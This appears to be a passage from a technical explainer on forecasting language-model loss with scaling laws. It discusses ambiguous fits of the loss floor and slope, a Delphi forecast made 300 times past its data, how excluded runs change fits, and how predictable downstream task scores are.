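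One is that the model has too little room to memorise its text. If the unpredictable part of each token is about 1.8 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), or 2.6 bits, then memorising the usual 20 tokens per parameter would take about 52 bits per parameter. A parameter stored in 16 bits cannot hold that much, so the model could not fit its training set exactly no matter how long it trained.

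The other is that a single pass gives the model little chance to fit accidental details. Training uses each token once and computes the loss on a batch before learning from it, so the training loss is close to a measurement on new text. This limits overfitting even in models that are large for their data. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, for example, has 6.7 billion parameters but was trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter. It belongs to Delphi, an open suite of language models trained with one recipe at many sizes.

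The Delphi runs show no sign of a tall peak. *Meta Models* (2026), a study of methods for predicting training results, used a predictor to estimate the loss of the smaller Delphi runs at each network width from the runs at other widths. The average error was 0.004 nats, and a tall peak at one width would probably have made it much larger. The experiments with repeated text also suggest there is no tall peak, because loss rose when models trained on the same tokens again. This evidence is indirect, since none of these studies measured loss at closely spaced training set sizes to look for a peak.

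### Two curves with different floors

Without a peak or a break, the floor is still hard to estimate. Take two invented learning curves, with n measured in multiples of the smallest training set:

2.0 + n^(−0.30) and 1.8 + 1.2·n^(−0.212)

| n | Loss, floor 2.0 | Loss, floor 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.54 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| 10,000 | 2.06 | 1.97 |
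| unlimited | 2.00 | 1.80 |

Between n = 1 and n = 100, the curves differ by at most about 1.4%, because the curve with the lower floor has a smaller exponent. The gap is widest near n = 7 and almost vanishes at n = 100, so even a very accurate measurement at n = 100 would not distinguish them. If repeated runs vary by 1%, an analyst can't reliably tell which curve is right.

The choice of curve matters for planning. The curve with the higher floor reaches a loss of 2.05 at n = 22,000, and the other reaches it at n = 1,600. The first curve never reaches 1.95, while the second does at about n = 18,000.

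Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found the same problem in real data. They examined the usual way to fit L(N,D), which is to start a numerical search from many combinations of the five constants and keep the best fit. On four published sets of training runs, they searched for other constants that fitted at least as well as that one, then extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute. The fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

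Better optimisation would narrow some of these ranges, since the standard search had found fits with misfits 2% to 180% above the smallest possible. It would not always be enough, because on artificial data two fits within 1% of the smallest possible misfit still gave compute estimates that differed 75-fold. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore built a search that discards regions of constants once it can prove that nothing in them fits well, then gives the full range of forecasts from the remaining constants.

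These factors look larger than the corresponding errors in loss because the curves are flat. Where loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a 5% difference in loss corresponds to a 2.7-fold difference in compute. The ranges also show only the extremes, without probabilities, so most good fits will disagree less.

### What small runs have predicted

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted L(N,D) to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. With thorough tuning, the law held when extrapolated about eightfold in model size and 60-fold in compute. Letting the learning rate decay at the end of training also cut the squared error on the largest models by 98%.

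The fitted floor varied wildly from one sample of small runs to the next, so the curves agreed near the data but spread apart at larger sizes. This made it harder to decide whether to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, before or after each main block. Placing them after the block seemed to do better at sizes beyond those tested if each design had its own fitted floor, but placing them before the block stayed ahead if both designs shared one. The group chose to place them before the block, which did better near the data and was easier to tune.

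Sometimes the data contain almost no information about the floor. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted loss against compute with the floor as a free parameter, and nearly every fit gave a floor of exactly zero. The true floor must be above zero because text is not perfectly predictable, but the losses in these runs were too far above it for the fits to estimate it.

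The slope can change as well. Zhao and Ren analyse training data that mix domains such as web text, code and mathematics, each with its own exponent. The quickly learned domains level off early, and the slow ones determine the loss later. If half of the initial excess loss falls with an exponent of 0.5 and the other half with 0.1, the local exponent of the total excess is 0.30 at first, 0.15 after a 100-fold increase in data and 0.11 after a 10,000-fold increase. A forecast from the early slope would be far too optimistic.

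Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, allowed for such a bend when they compared optimisers on models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. They fitted

L = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f)

to loss against compute. They call this a broken power law, although it is simpler than the formula of Caballero and colleagues. With positive constants its excess can only fall, and on log-log axes it can only become flatter, so it rules out peaks and sudden drops. All the optimisers shared the floor a. This prevents a noisy estimate of the floor from deciding which optimiser looks best at large scale, but it also assumes that none of them can reach a lower floor than the others.

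### A forecast 300 times past the data

Some long extrapolations have still been accurate. The Marin Community published a forecast of the final loss of its largest Delphi model before training it. The model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens using 10^23 operations, over 300 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss. With a compute exponent of 0.05, a 0.2% error in loss corresponds to a 4% error in compute.

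Because the forecast came first, nobody could adjust the method to match the result. But it is still a single success with one carefully designed recipe, which used fixed rules to set the learning rate and other settings at each size. Teams may also be less keen to publicise failed forecasts.

The result also depended on the forecasting method. *Meta Models* compared several methods on seven larger Delphi runs, the biggest of which was the 10^23 run.

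| Method | Average error (nats) |
|---|---|
| Pretrained table model, correcting a Chinchilla fit | 0.009 |
| Delphi team's forecast | 0.018 |
| Pretrained table model alone | 0.053 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.128 |
| Chinchilla fit alone | 0.149 |

Only the Delphi team made its forecast in advance, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. The best method predicted the loss from each run's settings, with the Chinchilla fit as a baseline. Without that baseline, its error was almost six times as large, which suggests that even a poor formula contains useful information about the trend. The method's error also grew as it extrapolated further, from 0.005 at 10^21 operations and 0.006 at 10^22 to 0.032 at 10^23.

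### When failed runs drop out of the fit

All these forecasts depend on which runs go into the fit. In *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.8-billion-parameter network on six sets of satellite images, ranging in size from 5,000 to 1 million. Three of the runs got stuck early at a high loss. A power law relating loss to the number of images explained 18% of the variation in log loss when fitted to all six runs, and 94% when fitted to only the three that did not get stuck.

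The second figure is weak evidence for a power law. A straight line has two constants, so three points leave very little to test. Three points with no trend would reach 94% or more about 16% of the time by chance. The fitted exponent was 0.03, so ten times as many images lower the loss by about 7%.

Leaving out the stuck runs was reasonable if the aim was to predict runs that train properly. But the learning curve C(n) is an average over all runs, including any that fail. With only one run at each size, a stuck run also looks just like a real peak in the curve. Wickrema and colleagues planned to repeat the failed sizes with new random seeds, which should usually remove a training accident but not a real peak.

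Explicit rules for excluding runs make such choices easier to check. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) removes unfinished runs, runs whose loss climbs too steeply during training, and runs whose final loss is above 4 or more than 0.3 above that of the best run with the same model and data size. Comparing runs of the same size is sensible because it doesn't exclude a size where every run does badly, as at a peak in the learning curve. The cutoff of 4 can still exclude such a size, and the comparison can't detect a failed run that is the only one at its size.

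### Loss and task scores

A forecast of loss can be accurate without accurately predicting what the model can do. Suppose a maths problem takes ten steps, and all of them must be right. If the chance of getting each step right rises smoothly from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of solving the problem rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. At 92% per step it would be 43%, so a small error in the forecast per-step accuracy becomes a large error in the forecast score.

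*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that related task scores to loss. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, were very noisy or showed no trend. The results also depended on the details of the experiment. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one research group's experiments but improved steadily in another's. Measuring loss on computer code instead of web text could change which training corpus looked better.

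The count comes from one set of experiments, and some irregular results may have simple causes. For example, a reading task showed no trend in one group's data because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho also say that better methods may overcome these problems.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts performance on tasks where small models score close to zero by giving the models hints of varying strength. The hints turn a hard benchmark into a series of easier ones on which small models do score. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the largest Delphi model scored 25.9%. A standard forecast from runs with at most a thousandth of its compute was 13 percentage points too low, while the forecast with hints was within 3 points. Adding runs with up to a tenth of the target's compute barely improved the standard forecast, which was still 12 points too low.

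*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses a network to extrapolate from the observed scores without assuming a formula. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for S-shaped curves. Averaging scores over tasks also makes forecasts more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, forecasts of aggregate scores across a tenfold increase in compute were off by 6 percentage points on average.

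Researchers disagree about how well loss alone indicates a model's abilities. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues argue that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when nobody can predict those abilities in advance. If so, a team that only wants a better architecture can compare losses without forecasting task performance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites contrary evidence from Liu and colleagues, who found that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. Loss is a much less reliable guide when the training data change.

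### How to make and report a forecast

The most direct test of a fit is to leave out the largest runs and predict them from the rest. Predicting runs ten times larger than those in the fit does not show that it will hold for runs 300 times larger. Zhao and Ren recommend in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that analysts also repeat runs with different seeds and check whether the remaining errors drift in one direction as the runs get larger, which would suggest that the slope or the floor is wrong.

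Local exponents can show such a drift. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) trained image classifiers with 22,000 to 19.8 million parameters on a fixed dataset, scaling model size rather than data. For one family of networks, a power law with an exponent of 0.106 explained 91% of the variation in log error, but the local exponent between the two largest models was only 0.006. Doubling the model size again would cut the error by 7% under the single power law, but by only 0.4% at the latest local exponent. Local exponents are noisy, though. If each loss is off by 0.5%, an exponent calculated from two runs, one with twice the data of the other, is typically off by 0.01, which is about as large as the difference between the two invented curves at n = 100.

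The next step is to compare formulas based on different assumptions about the floor and the slope. The choice between them hardly matters if their predictions at the target size are close. If they fit the small runs equally well but their predictions at the target differ, as with the two invented curves, the range between those predictions is part of the forecast.

An interval should become wider with distance. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, show how to calculate one. They fit a straight line to the logarithms of loss, model size and data, and use the scatter around it to estimate the uncertainty at full scale. With five sizes, each twice the last, and a scatter of 0.5%, the same method gives these 90% intervals for the average loss:

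| Distance beyond the largest run | 90% interval |
|---|---|
| none | ±0.9% |
| 10× | ±2.0% |
| 100× | ±3.3% |
| 1,000× | ±4.5% |

These intervals are calculated as if the straight line were exactly right. At n = 10,000, 100 times past the data, the two invented curves differ by about 4.5%, and the intervals don't account for the source of that difference. A realistic interval has to include the difference between formulas as well, and the result could still fall outside it if the curve breaks beyond the data.

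Chen and colleagues also show why several small runs are better than one. Information about film genres made their recommendation model worse when they trained it on a small part of the data, but better when they used all of it. If model and data shrink together, five runs at 10% to 50% of full scale take 55% of the compute of one full run. Lourie and colleagues note that the smallest and largest sizes influence the fitted slope most, so tuning mistakes distort it most at those sizes.

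Finally, a forecast should state its training recipe and where the data will come from. The largest Delphi model used 600 billion tokens. With 300 times more compute and an even split between model size and data, its successor would need about 17 times as many tokens, or 10 trillion. If the developers don't have that much fresh text, they will have to repeat some of what they have, and a law fitted to single-pass runs will no longer apply.
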